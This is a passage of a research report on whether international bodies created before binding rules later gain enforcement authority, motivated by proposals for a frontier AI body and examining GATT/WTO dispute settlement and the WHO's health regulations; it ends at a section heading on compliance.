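# Do international bodies created before binding rules later gain real enforcement authority?

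## What counts as founding a body early, and what counts as enforcement

States have often set up an international body before agreeing on many rules for it to apply. Some of these bodies later gained power to inspect governments, rule against them or authorise penalties, while others have gone on holding meetings and publishing reports. The reasons for this difference matter for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because governments are now discussing such a body. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, had called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked United Nations members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed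 thresholds. The leaders want binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, so a body could easily be founded well before binding rules are agreed. Founding one now might bring such rules closer if early bodies tend to gain enforcement powers. If they tend to stay as they began, it could lead to entrenchment, in which an early weak arrangement makes strong rules less likely later, for instance because governments can point to it as proof that they have acted.

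### Binding rules and soft law

*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes a long dispute over where binding law ends. Many lawyers draw a single line between binding and non-binding texts, and some object to the phrase "soft law" because they consider all law binding by definition. Scholars more interested in how rules work once in force think the line is illusory, since domestic statutes also differ widely in how much they change behavior.

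*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaced the single scale with three dimensions. Obligation is whether a state has legally committed itself, so that others may judge its conduct by the rules and procedures of international law. Precision is how unambiguously a rule states the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states have given a third party, such as a court or a secretariat, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly write further rules.

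Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is legally binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise, but its parties made clear that they did not intend it to be legally binding.

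A treaty can also bind states while saying little about what they must do. The Ramsar Convention legally obliges its parties to promote the "wise use" of wetlands in their territory. Bodansky and Diringer (2010) remark in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* that nobody could tell from the words alone what wise use would be, and the parties had to define it in later decisions.

This report separates binding rules from soft law by legal obligation alone. A binding rule is one that states are legally obliged to follow, usually under a treaty or a power that a treaty grants, however loose its wording. Soft law consists of written standards that others expect states or firms to follow, though no law obliges them to. Soft law is often a first step toward a treaty, but Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments unhappy with an existing agreement sometimes promote new soft law to undermine it,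 especially when powerful states disagree about who gains and who loses.

If a weak body has the authority to interpret its own rules, vague wording increases its power. When no third party has that authority, each government interprets the rules for itself, usually to its own advantage. *The Concept of Legalization* and *The Concept of International Delegation* both make this point, and negotiators know it. At the 1998 conference that approved the charter of the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of every crime because it wanted to keep delegation narrow. The founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), by contrast, was looser and gave the Fund's governing board the power to interpret it. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) recounts that the Fund used this power, without any treaty amendment, to settle whether it could make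 a member's access to money depend on the member's economic performance. Founders who leave a charter vague to get it signed may therefore give the body more power than they intended.

### Five levels of enforcement

Enforcement authority is a body's recognised power to check compliance, determine that a breach has occurred, and impose or authorise sanctions for it. Bodies rarely acquire all these powers at once, so it helps to place each body on a scale.

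| Enforcement level | What the body may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Host discussion or research only |
| 1 | Collect reports that states write about themselves |
| 2 | Carry out independent audits or inspections |
| 3 | Formally find that a state has broken a rule |
| 4 | Authorise or apply a penalty |

The 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution began close to level 0. Governments did not yet agree on how serious acid rain was, so they provided for pollution monitoring and scientific research instead of making commitments. The step from level 1 to level 2 changes who gathers the facts. The political scientist Dai notes that under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty organisation carries out routine and special inspections, whereas most human rights treaties rely heavily on governments' reports about themselves.

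A body can hold a power for years before using it. European states adopted their human rights convention in 1950. By Bodansky and Diringer's account, they took eight years to constitute the European Court of Human Rights, which decided its first case two years later and found its first violation eight years after that. The court therefore had level 3 authority on paper for about a decade before it ruled against any government. That authority covered only governments that had accepted its compulsory jurisdiction, which many still had not done in 1970. By 2010 the court was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year. A claim about when a body gained enforcement authority has to specify which of these events counts.

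The scale measures authority, not results, for the same reason that Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition of legalisation. If legal powers counted as strong only when states obeyed, nobody could ask whether the powers had caused the obedience. Counting penalties is no better. Downs (1998) points out in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that a body that rarely punishes anyone may be weak, or its threats may work so well that hardly anyone breaks the rules.

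Level 4 also doesn't specify who applies the penalty. Sometimes the body does. The IMF can withhold money, and the United Nations Security Council imposed inspections, destruction of weapons and compensation payments on Iraq. More often, a body authorises its members to act, and they bear the cost. The committee that supervises CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, recommends that members suspend trade with a country that persistently fails to comply, but each member has to stop the shipments itself. Markets can also apply the penalty. If banks and investors treat a published finding as a warning, the body only has to publish it. This is roughly how the lists of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, hurt the countries named on them.

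Economists and political scientists often use "enforcement" more broadly than this. For Downs, it covers any threatened action that would cancel out the gain from breaking a rule, such as withholding a loan, organising sanctions among a few states, or stalling an unrelated negotiation. It matters little whether international law permits the action. In this sense, states can enforce a rule without an international body, so a rise in punishment does not by itself mean that an institution has gained authority.

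### Four places to start

"Founding a body early" can describe very different arrangements.

A body may begin without substantive rules. Downs gives the examples of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, whose early agreements often did little more than state principles or set up places to negotiate. A government has little to gain by cheating on such agreements. A framework convention comes close to this model, since it is a treaty that first sets aims and provides for meetings and a secretariat, and leaves precise duties to later agreements called protocols.

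Another body may start with few rules but have the legal power to make them. It often does so through an opt-out procedure, in which a new rule binds every member that does not object or declare a difference by a deadline. Abbott and colleagues rank forms of delegated rule-making from weak to strong. A forum for negotiations ranks lowest, and binding regulations with consent or opt-out rank second highest, below binding regulations with centralised enforcement. Two organisations that start with equally few rules can therefore be almost at opposite ends of the ranking.

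States may also write rules without creating a body to oversee them, as with the 1963 test ban. Or they may create both but no means of enforcement, as with CITES, which began with basic institutions and no compliance system. In 1979 its parties set up a standing committee, which later reviewed individual countries and then recommended trade suspensions, a measure the treaty's text does not specifically provide for. Other bodies of this type have developed differently. Downs mentions a long series of ambitious agreements under eleven international fisheries commissions that remained weakly enforced and had predictable compliance problems.

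Three organisations often cited as proof that institutions can come before rules don't fit that description well. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had binding tariff rules before it had an organisation; states applied it provisionally and gave it no formal institution. The World Health Organization (WHO) was making binding regulations by 1951, three years after its founding. The founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), signed in 1944, let it set standards on operations and safety, though members could opt out. WHO and ICAO therefore started with a legal power that a purely advisory body lacks. All three cases are limited evidence about a body with neither rules nor the power to make them, and anyone who cites them for that purpose needs to explain where the missing power would come from.

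Gradual growth is nonetheless common. In *Pathways to international cooperation*, Abbott and Snidal (2009) observe that states sometimes move directly from little cooperation to a great deal, but more often take intermediate steps such as non-binding declarations, vague undertakings or agreements among a few countries. They attribute this to uncertainty, because a government unsure about the problem, its partners or its own voters can commit to a little, learn, and then commit to more. Bodansky and Diringer add a second reason, which is that an institution earns trust only by building a record that states can inspect. They also warn that the process is not inevitable. Even the European Community went backwards in 1966, when the Luxembourg Compromise limited the majority voting provided for in its founding treaty.

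### Three theories of what happens next

Three schools of scholars disagree about whether a weak body needs enforcement authority and what would cause it to gain some.

The managerial school treats non-compliance as a problem for joint management. Chayes and Chayes argue that governments only infrequently violate a treaty deliberately. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the social and economic changes the treaty demands take time. They assume that states tend to comply, because officials save effort by following an existing rule instead of repeatedly reassessing whether it is worthwhile, and because governments helped to shape the bargain and feel some duty to honour it. They acknowledge that nobody can prove this assumption or the opposite one. They illustrate the difficulty of measuring compliance with Iraq, which consistently respected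 the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait.

If they are right, an early body can do most of its useful work at levels 1 and 2 by clarifying rules, giving poorer states money and expertise, and making everyone's conduct visible. Compliance would improve without penalties, so a body that never reached level 4 would not have failed. A loose first agreement would not be a failure either, since it may lead to more serious attention to the problem.

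Downs doubts that ambiguity and incapacity are so unintentional. Negotiators may write an ambiguous clause because they could not agree but still wanted a treaty to sign, and a government partly chooses how much to spend on carrying out a treaty. This makes the dispute testable. If ambiguity is accidental, states should clear it up fairly easily once someone points it out, but if it hides a real disagreement, talks about clarifying it should stall on the same point as the original talks.

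Downs belongs to the political-economy school, which ties the need for penalties to the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a rule makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance with treaties is generally good but question what follows from it. They imagine a school-board member who counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has slashed rehearsals. She finds equally few in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that the under-rehearsed orchestras switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, so a good record of compliance may only show that they chose easy ones.

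A simple model of two states cutting tariffs makes the link between depth and punishment exact. Without a treaty both tariffs stand at 100 percent. A state that cheats gains for one round, after which the other side punishes it by returning to high tariffs for T rounds. Cheating does not pay as long as

g ≤ l × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

where g is the one-round gain from cheating, l is what the cheat loses in each round of punishment, and δ is the discount factor, the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. Deeper cuts raise g faster than they raise l, so the punishment has to last longer. With δ at 0.95, Downs and colleagues found that two rounds of punishment were enough to support a 5 percent cut in tariffs. Punishment without end could support a cut of only 37.19 percent, because the sum in brackets can never exceed 19. The exact figures depend on the assumptions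 about tariffs and discounting, but the general relationship does not need them: the more a treaty asks, the more a cheat stands to gain, and the larger the threat must be.

The school accepts that some agreements need no penalties. Where states only have to coordinate, as with rules for bank transfers between countries or for emergencies at sea, no state gains by breaking the rules. Downs expects these agreements to come first, while governments still distrust one another, so enforcement will seem to matter little in a young field of cooperation, though the field may look quite different thirty years later. On this theory, a body gains penalties when its members want deeper rules, and they accept the rules and the penalties as one bargain. Age alone does not bring penalties, so a body whose rules stay shallow can stay at level 1 indefinitely. Governments may even prefer weak penalties. Downs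 suggests that this was true of GATT, whose members wanted to discourage frequent violations but could each imagine a recession in which they would want to break the rules themselves.

The transformational school offers the most encouragement to anyone who wants to found a body now and settle its powers later. Its members believe that taking part changes what states want. Officials deliberate together, learn about the problem, and come to favour more cooperation than they did on joining. Downs, who is a critic, reduces their advice to four design rules:

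- Admit every state, or nearly every state.
- Keep the first commitments soft, with few if any targets or timetables.
- Require near unanimity for decisions.
- Handle non-compliance by negotiation and avoid coercion.

On this view, strong enforcement at the start would do harm because it would keep reluctant states away and turn members into adversaries. If the view is right, broad, weak bodies should deepen over time, and their members should change their positions more than states outside.

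Downs objects that new technology and changing prices usually move governments more than discussion does, and that information about a problem also reaches non-members, if a little later. He also tested the theory on a set of environmental agreements and found the broad, weak ones disappointing. More generally, he argues that starting with a broad membership can delay deeper integration. Suppose France and Germany had put off the European Coal and Steel Community and brought Britain into an arrangement weak enough for it to accept. How many years of discussion would it have taken to change British minds, and how much integration would the others have given up in the meantime? Willing states could instead begin with a small agreement that has real enforcement and admit others as their interests change. Whether that is wiser depends on how fast a small, strict agreement gains members compared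 with how fast a large, loose one deepens. Downs concedes that the small agreement is a poor choice if the states left out never join, or if the problem cannot be solved without them, as can happen in security.

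## Trade: from GATT to the WTO

GATT ended up without an organisation by accident. From 1946 to 1948 governments negotiated a charter for an International Trade Organization (ITO), which was meant to absorb GATT, the temporary tariff agreement of 1947. The United States never ratified the charter, and governments abandoned it in 1950. Hudec (1999), in *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*, recounts that GATT then stood alone, with a code of legal obligations and only a very primitive structure for administering it. Members had begun applying GATT provisionally in January 1948, and *GATT disputes*, a history by the secretariat of its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), reports that they were still doing so almost half a century later.

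The original GATT had some provision for dispute settlement, so Bodansky and Diringer go too far in stating that it had none. Under Article XXIII, a government that thought it was losing a benefit of the agreement could take the matter to the members as a group, who had to investigate and then make recommendations or give a ruling. If the members considered the case serious enough, they could authorise the complaining government to withdraw tariff concessions from the other side. GATT's members therefore had level 4 authority on paper from the start, but they lacked judges, a procedure and any habit of using the power.

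### Panels that needed the loser's consent

At first members referred complaints to working parties, in which the governments in dispute sat alongside others and tried to agree on a report. During the 1950s, without amending the treaty, they turned to panels of three to seven delegates from neutral countries, who ruled on the merits. A panel's ruling became binding only when the membership adopted it, and although the treaty permitted majority voting, members decided by consensus. A government could therefore block the appointment of a panel to hear a complaint against it, the adoption of a ruling it had lost, and any retaliation afterwards.

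The early panels wrote vague rulings because the political climate in many leading countries was hostile to GATT. According to Hudec, the procedure still worked because the officials involved had negotiated together since 1946 and knew what they had meant, and defendants almost always complied once members had approved a ruling. Members authorised retaliation only once in GATT's history, by the Netherlands against the United States in the early 1950s, and the Dutch never carried it out.

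Then governments stopped using the panels. The new European Community wanted legal leeway for its special trade arrangements, and the richer members did not much want to litigate a long list of claims from developing countries. Adjudication returned in the 1970s because trade barriers had changed. Anyone can check a tariff against a schedule, but subsidies and product regulations need general rules and somebody to apply them to particular cases. In 1979, at the end of the Tokyo Round of negotiations, governments agreed on a written panel procedure. They also added side agreements, or codes, on subjects such as subsidies and dumping. Most codes had their own dispute procedure, and each bound only the governments that signed it.

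Hiring lawyers may have mattered as much as the 1979 text. After several embarrassingly poor rulings in the late 1970s and early 1980s, the GATT secretariat persuaded governments to let it add a legal staff. The lawyers helped panels produce better-reasoned decisions, and governments responded by bringing harder cases. Hudec counts an average of 9.2 cases a year in 1980–84, 12.8 in 1985–89 and 15.8 in 1990–93.

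Hudec argues that defendants cooperated with a procedure they could block because governments, including the two largest powers, wanted a working legal system for their own future complaints. Events near the end of GATT support him. By the end of 1990 negotiators had agreed on a replacement system without a veto, so blocking a GATT ruling could no longer damage a system that governments would need later. Of the last 29 GATT panel rulings, 12 were not adopted, including six of the final nine. Hudec calls these "free" vetoes. He served on five trade panels and advised governments and the secretariat for decades, and he admits that no meaningful documents exist for many of his judgements. But the adoption figures are hard to explain if governments had previously held back only out of politeness.

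### How well the GATT procedure worked

*A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) provides the fullest record, covering 207 complaints from 1948 to 1989. Of these, 88 led to a ruling, 64 ended with the defendant settling or conceding, and 55 lapsed. The researchers measured success only among the 139 complaints that were legally valid and had a known result, so that GATT would not be blamed for failing to enforce bad claims. Of those 139 complaints, 67 won a ruling, 63 ended with the defendant settling or conceding, and nine were dropped by the complainant although the researchers judged them valid.

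| Period | Complaints filed | Valid, with known result | Fully satisfied | Fully or partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–59 | 53 | 38 | 74% | 97% |
| 1960s | 7 | 7 | 43% | 100% |
| 1970s | 32 | 19 | 47% | 95% |
| 1980s | 115 | 75 | 57% | 81% |
| Whole period | 207 | 139 | 60% | 88% |

The success rate fell from 97 percent before 1980 to 81 percent in the 1980s, when GATT's panels became most like a court. Hudec and colleagues attribute part of the fall to growing confidence. GATT's managers had avoided disputes they could not win in the early decades, but in the 1980s governments challenged measures with strong domestic political support. Panels also answered more directly, finding a violation in 85 percent of their rulings, up from 68 percent.

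The rest of the fall was less healthy, because some governments had begun to impose illegal trade restrictions to force concessions from others. All seven valid complaints that governments abandoned in the 1980s concerned such restrictions. Three of the restrictions were meant to make another country limit its exports, three to make another country open its market, and one to change how Canada treated the killing of baby seals.

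The 88 percent success rate also counts partial compliance as success. Of the 67 rulings of violation with known results, only 37 led the defendant to comply fully in direct response. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) cites a less favorable study by Busch and Reinhardt, in which defendants complied fully with only two-fifths of the rulings against them and ignored nearly a third. The number of disputes is also uncertain, because GATT never defined the term. The WTO's history counts 316 up to 1995, half of them in the last ten years of that period.

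Whichever count is right, a few members dominated the system. The United States, the European Community or one of the Community's members took part in 190 of Hudec's 207 cases.

### How governments gave up the veto

In December 1988, two years into the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations, governments agreed on procedural improvements that applied from 1989 and made the appointment of a panel almost automatic. They considered changing the loser's power to block a ruling but decided against it. The prevailing view was that adjudication worked better when defendants took part voluntarily.

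Within a year they had changed their minds. Under Section 301 of its trade law, the United States could impose restrictions on countries that it judged to be breaking trade agreements or treating its exports unreasonably. Congress greatly expanded this power in 1988, and the other members called a special session of the GATT Council to demand that Washington change course. American officials replied that GATT was too slow and too weak to protect their exporters, citing the veto in particular. The other members then offered to accept a stricter procedure if the United States stopped imposing Section 301 sanctions on its own authority. Washington accepted a legal obligation to stop, though it would not guarantee that it would never impose such sanctions again.

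The result was the Dispute Settlement Understanding of 1994, which took effect with the WTO in January 1995. Its main change was to reverse GATT's consensus rule, which had let a single government block a ruling. Under the WTO, a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

| Step | GATT before 1989 | GATT after the 1989 improvements | WTO from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
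| Appointing a panel | Defendant could block | Nearly automatic | Automatic |
| Making the ruling binding | Loser could block | Loser could block | Automatic unless all members reject it |
| Appeal | None | None | To a standing Appellate Body |
| Authorising retaliation | Loser could block | Loser could block | Automatic unless all members reject it |

One dispute over American taxes went through both the GATT and WTO systems. In 1972 the European Community complained about a law that let American exporters defer tax on part of their profits by routing sales through a special type of company, the Domestic International Sales Corporation. A GATT panel found a violation, and the United States blocked the ruling for four years. The United States had meanwhile complained about the tax practices of France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which also blocked the panel rulings against them. Members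 dealt with all four reports in December 1981, with an understanding that in effect reversed the three findings against the European countries. In 1984 Congress replaced the American law with one that left much of the problem uncorrected. Hudec and colleagues count this as partial satisfaction.

The Europeans challenged the replacement law at the WTO in November 1997. A panel ruled against the United States, the Appellate Body upheld the finding in 2000, and when Congress passed another version, the Europeans won again. In 2002 arbitrators set the permitted retaliation at about 4 billion dollars a year. The European Union started to raise duties in March 2004, and Congress repealed the tax break that October. The case took seven years, and the American government delayed for as long as it could. But it could no longer block the finding or the penalty, or trade a blocked ruling against itself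 for a blocked ruling against someone else.

### Practice, bargain or threat

Much in the WTO's case supports Bodansky and Diringer's explanation, which is trust earned through a visible record. Hudec shows that many of the 1994 provisions merely repeat what GATT panels were already doing, and governments would hardly have accepted automatic rulings from an institution that had never written a good one. The difficulty is that in December 1988 members still chose to keep the veto, after forty years of experience that included the most successful decade of adjudication, and trust can't have grown much in the following eleven months.

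The American threat explains the timing far better. Hudec concludes that governments faced either an almost certain legal breakdown soon or a serious risk of failure later, and chose the later risk. He doubts that they had become any more willing to obey. The threat made members remove the main weakness of an institution that practice had already built. A similar threat would probably have achieved little in 1965, when the panels were idle and there was no body of practice to make compulsory.

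A third explanation is the scope of the Uruguay Round, which extended trade law to services and intellectual property and tightened the rules on farming and textiles. The political-economy school would expect governments to want stronger penalties for deeper promises. The sequence only partly supports this, since negotiators had settled the outline of the dispute system by late 1989, well before the round ended. The wider bargain seems to have mattered more for turning that outline into law. If the round had collapsed, the new procedure might well have failed too. Bearce and colleagues cite the trade scholar Richard Steinberg for the view that the United States and the European Community closed the round through the "raw use of power".

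Governments used the new system heavily, challenging 98 measures between January 1995 and May 1998. That is 29.7 a year, about 60 percent more than Hudec projected from the GATT trend. Some of the increase came from the many new obligations they could now bring cases over. Bown (2004) found that developing countries had more economic success as complainants under the WTO than under GATT, but warned that it may be premature to credit the stronger legal process. Threats of retaliation still affected outcomes, and developing countries may have changed which disputes they started.

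### Weak penalties as insurance

Downs suggested that GATT's members preferred weak penalties, which could explain why they accepted them for so long even if they wanted a working legal system. The idea goes back to *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), a book he wrote with David Rocke. A government signing a trade agreement does not know how hard its own industries will press for protection in five years, so a penalty mild enough to bear works as insurance against that pressure.

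As a simplified example, suppose that protecting an industry benefits a government by 2 units in an ordinary year and 10 in a recession, and harms its trading partner by 5.

- With a penalty below 2, both governments protect their industries every year.
- With a penalty above 10, neither ever does, even in a recession, when the one would gain more than the other lost.
- With a penalty of 5, each keeps its market open in ordinary years and breaks the rule in recessions.

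If both countries expect recessions equally often, both do best with the penalty of 5. More generally, a government breaks the rule when its gain exceeds the penalty, so the best penalty equals the harm done to the partner. A harsher penalty prevents some breaches that both sides would have accepted in advance.

The insurance idea fits GATT's record of one authorised retaliation in nearly fifty years, but so does the explanation that members could not agree on anything stronger. The December 1988 decision is slightly better evidence for insurance, because governments considered a stronger rule and rejected it, although the reason they gave was that voluntary participation worked better. Governments also kept some of their insurance in 1994. WTO retaliation normally may not exceed the harm that the illegal measure causes, which is close to the penalty in the example, and a losing government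 owes nothing for past damage. It can keep a measure it values and accept the retaliation, but it can no longer avoid being judged. On Downs and Rocke's reasoning, governments had accepted a stricter contract than they wanted, and one of them was likely to look for a way out.

### Did a larger membership make GATT shallower?

Downs warned about starting with a broad membership. In trade, membership grew over decades, and Bearce and colleagues tested whether GATT and the WTO increased trade less as they expanded. They used a gravity model, a standard method that predicts one country's imports from another using factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. They estimated how much more two countries traded when both belonged to GATT and, separately, when both belonged to the WTO, letting each effect vary with the number of members. Both institutions raised trade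 most when they had the fewest members. As more countries joined, the effect shrank until it was no longer statistically significant.

Bearce and colleagues attribute this to consensus decision-making. Each new member could veto new rules, so GATT struggled to restrict the non-tariff barriers and undervalued currencies that governments turned to once tariffs were bound. Panels also had more governments to avoid offending. Another possible cause, which Bearce and colleagues acknowledge, is that tariffs were very high after the war and members made the easiest cuts first. Membership also rose more or less steadily, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of other changes over the same period.

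The study also measures trade rather than legal authority, and the two diverged. GATT's panels gained most of their authority in the 1980s, when GATT had more than eighty members, and the veto disappeared after membership had grown further. Broad membership evidently does not rule out stronger enforcement, though in this case two dominant economies had to push the change through. Writing new rules has been harder. Members began the Doha Round in 2001, effectively abandoned it in 2015, and have not completed a full round since the WTO opened.

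### The veto returns

The 1994 reform removed the veto over rulings but still let any government block the appointment of judges. The Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. Under Presidents Obama and Trump, the United States repeatedly blocked appointments as judges' terms ran out, and in December 2019 only one judge remained. Zhou's *China, EU join 19-member temporary global trade dispute system* reports that the body ceased to function on 11 December 2019.

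The United States complains that the judges exceeded their authority by creating rights and obligations that members had never negotiated. At a meeting in October 2026, US officials listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Whatever the merits of each example, the failure of the Doha Round made the complaint harder to resolve. Members who dislike how a court interprets a treaty can normally amend the treaty, but WTO members had become almost unable to agree on new text.

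The halt ended appellate review and also gave losing members back their veto. Under the 1994 rules, members cannot adopt a panel ruling while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a body without judges stays pending indefinitely. The loser can therefore block a ruling by filing an appeal, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". Panels can still investigate and publish a finding of breach, but once the loser appeals, the finding never becomes binding and the winner never obtains permission to retaliate.

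Some members have created a way around this. The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement took effect on 30 April 2020 (European Commission, *Interim appeal arrangement for WTO disputes becomes effective*, 2020). It relies on a clause of the Dispute Settlement Understanding that permits arbitration by agreement. Participants promise in advance to send appeals to arbitrators drawn at random from a standing pool of ten, and to accept the award. The arrangement had produced its first appeal award by the time *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023) described how it works.

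The arrangement started with 19 participants, counting the European Union as one. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the total to 62 members, counting each EU state separately, with 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to it. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) does not list the United States or India, and only Cambodia has joined since. The WTO keeps its level 4 authority among participants, but in other disputes a ruling again becomes binding only if the losing party chooses not to block it.

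Efforts to repair the system for all members have gone badly. In June 2022 ministers set 2024 as the deadline for reforming dispute settlement. An informal process led by the Guatemalan diplomat Marco Molina produced a draft text in February 2024, but his government reportedly dismissed him a week later and his talks ended. Members missed the deadline, and Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) lists no reported movement on dispute settlement reform since December 2024. A ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on WTO reform in general. That autumn delegates were attending information sessions on topics such as making panel reports final without an appeal. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain unable to function for years.

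The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that members start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States again refused. At the same meeting, Brazil requested a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent. The United States had imposed them after two investigations under Section 301, the law whose expansion had led governments to give up the veto in 1989. The United States objected to the request, which a defendant may do once. If Brazil asks again, it will get its panel. If the panel then rules against the United States, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case.

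## Health: the WHO and its regulations from 1951 to the Pandemic Agreement

WHO members have had binding health regulations since 1951, so if enforcement tends to follow binding rules, it has had 75 years to develop.

### Rules that bind members who stay silent

Most treaties bind only the states that ratify them. Article 21 of WHO's constitution works differently. It lets the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members, adopt regulations on five subjects, which Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette, printed in full:

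- quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease
- the naming of diseases, causes of death and public health practices
- standards for diagnostic procedures
- the safety, purity and potency of medicines and similar products in international trade
- the advertising and labelling of those products

Article 22 makes this rule-making opt-out, so a member that objects must send the Director-General, WHO's head, a rejection or reservation in time. If its parliament acts too slowly, the country is bound by the rules, whereas it would stay outside an ordinary treaty.

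The power is narrow, and the Assembly has used it for only two sets of regulations, on the naming of diseases and on quarantine. Neither article provides for inspections or penalties, so the founders gave WHO a strong power to write rules without settling who would enforce them.

WHO also inherited most of its first rules. Governments held the first International Sanitary Conference in 1851. *An Awkward Fit*, a history of international health politics, counts 14 such conferences and also lists conventions in 1892, 1903, 1912 and 1926 and a permanent office from 1907. Binding health rules therefore existed more than half a century before WHO, whose 1951 regulations merged the earlier agreements into one text.

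### Six diseases and good reasons to hide them

The International Sanitary Regulations of 1951 covered cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus, according to *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective*. The Assembly renamed them the International Health Regulations in 1969. Accounts differ on whether the 1969 list still had six diseases or only four. In 1981, with smallpox eradicated, members cut the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever. Doctors described the first cases of AIDS that year, but the Regulations did not cover it.

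Members had to notify WHO of outbreaks of the listed diseases. According to *Assessment of core capacities for the International Health Regulations (IHR[2005])*, a study of Uganda, the 1969 version also required vaccination certificates for some travellers, the removal of rats and insects from ships and aircraft, and detailed health measures at ports and airports.

These details rested on a bargain that the legal scholar David Fidler calls the "classical regime". *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* summarises it as two principles: states report disease, and other states limit the restrictions that harm trade. Each principle depends on the other. A government will report cholera more readily if it expects its neighbours to keep buying its fish. The 1969 Regulations capped the measures a state could take against the listed diseases, but nobody enforced the cap.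 Peru reported cholera in 1991 and lost hundreds of millions of dollars in trade and tourism.

Such cases discouraged some governments from reporting infections. David Heymann, an epidemiologist who worked on the revision of the Regulations at WHO, told the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022 that some countries had failed to report because they feared sanctions that would hurt their economies. WHO could do little about it. It published the information governments gave it in a weekly bulletin, and other countries took whatever precautions they chose. WHO stayed at enforcement level 1 for half a century.

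### SARS and the 2005 Regulations

In 1995 the Assembly asked for a revision of the Regulations. New diseases kept appearing that they did not cover, and governments no longer controlled the news about outbreaks as they once had. Drafting was slow, but before the new text was finished WHO set up the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network as part of the revision. Through the network, institutes around the world share information and send staff to outbreaks.

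Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which killed almost 800 people, appeared in southern China in November 2002. It was not one of the three diseases that states had to report under the Regulations, and China's government gave WHO official figures only in February 2003. WHO issued a global alert in March. In April it advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and the neighbouring province of Guangdong, although the Regulations gave it no explicit power to issue such advice.

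That May, the Assembly told the Director-General to take unofficial reports into account without waiting for the revision. Negotiators sped up their work in 2004, members adopted the new Regulations in May 2005, and these took effect in June 2007. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes the Assembly as "pushed into action" by SARS.

SARS is a fair explanation for the timing of the revision, which had dragged on for eight years before the outbreak and was finished two years after it. It explains less of the content. The network already existed, and WHO had spent the spring of 2003 acting on unofficial information and warning travellers. Governments then wrote into law much of what WHO had just done, as they had with GATT's panels.

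### New powers over information

The 2007 article *Global Public Health Security* lists five substantive changes to the regulations, starting with their wider scope. States must now report any event that may become an international emergency, whatever its cause, within 24 hours of assessing it. The table compares the two versions of the regulations.

| | 1969 Regulations, as amended in 1981 | 2005 Regulations |
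|---|---|---|
| What states must report | Cholera, plague and yellow fever | Any event that may be an international emergency |
| Where WHO may get its information | Official notifications | Any source, but it must first ask the state concerned to verify |
| Declaring an emergency | No power | The Director-General decides, even if the state disagrees |
| Limits on travel and trade measures | A binding ceiling for the listed diseases | Non-binding advice, which states may exceed under certain conditions |
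| Inspection without consent | None | None |
| Penalties | None | None |

When WHO hears of an outbreak from a newspaper, a doctor or another government, it asks the affected state to verify the report. The state has 24 hours to send a first reply and any public health information it has. WHO then offers to help assess the risk. If the state refuses the offer, and the danger is great enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

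The Director-General can also declare a public health emergency of international concern. He or she consults the affected state and, if they still disagree after 48 hours, asks a committee of outside experts for its view. The Director-General then decides. No government has a veto, which is unusual for a decision that can greatly reduce a country's tourist trade.

WHO can send a team into a state only if that state agrees. No court or committee is responsible for ruling that a state broke the Regulations, and a state can be taken to arbitration only if it has accepted arbitration. WHO advice has replaced the binding limit on how far states may restrict travel and trade. A state may go further than WHO recommends if its measures rest on scientific principles and available evidence and are no more restrictive than reasonable alternatives. If the measures seriously disrupt traffic, the state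 must explain them to WHO, which can ask it to reconsider.

### How well states complied

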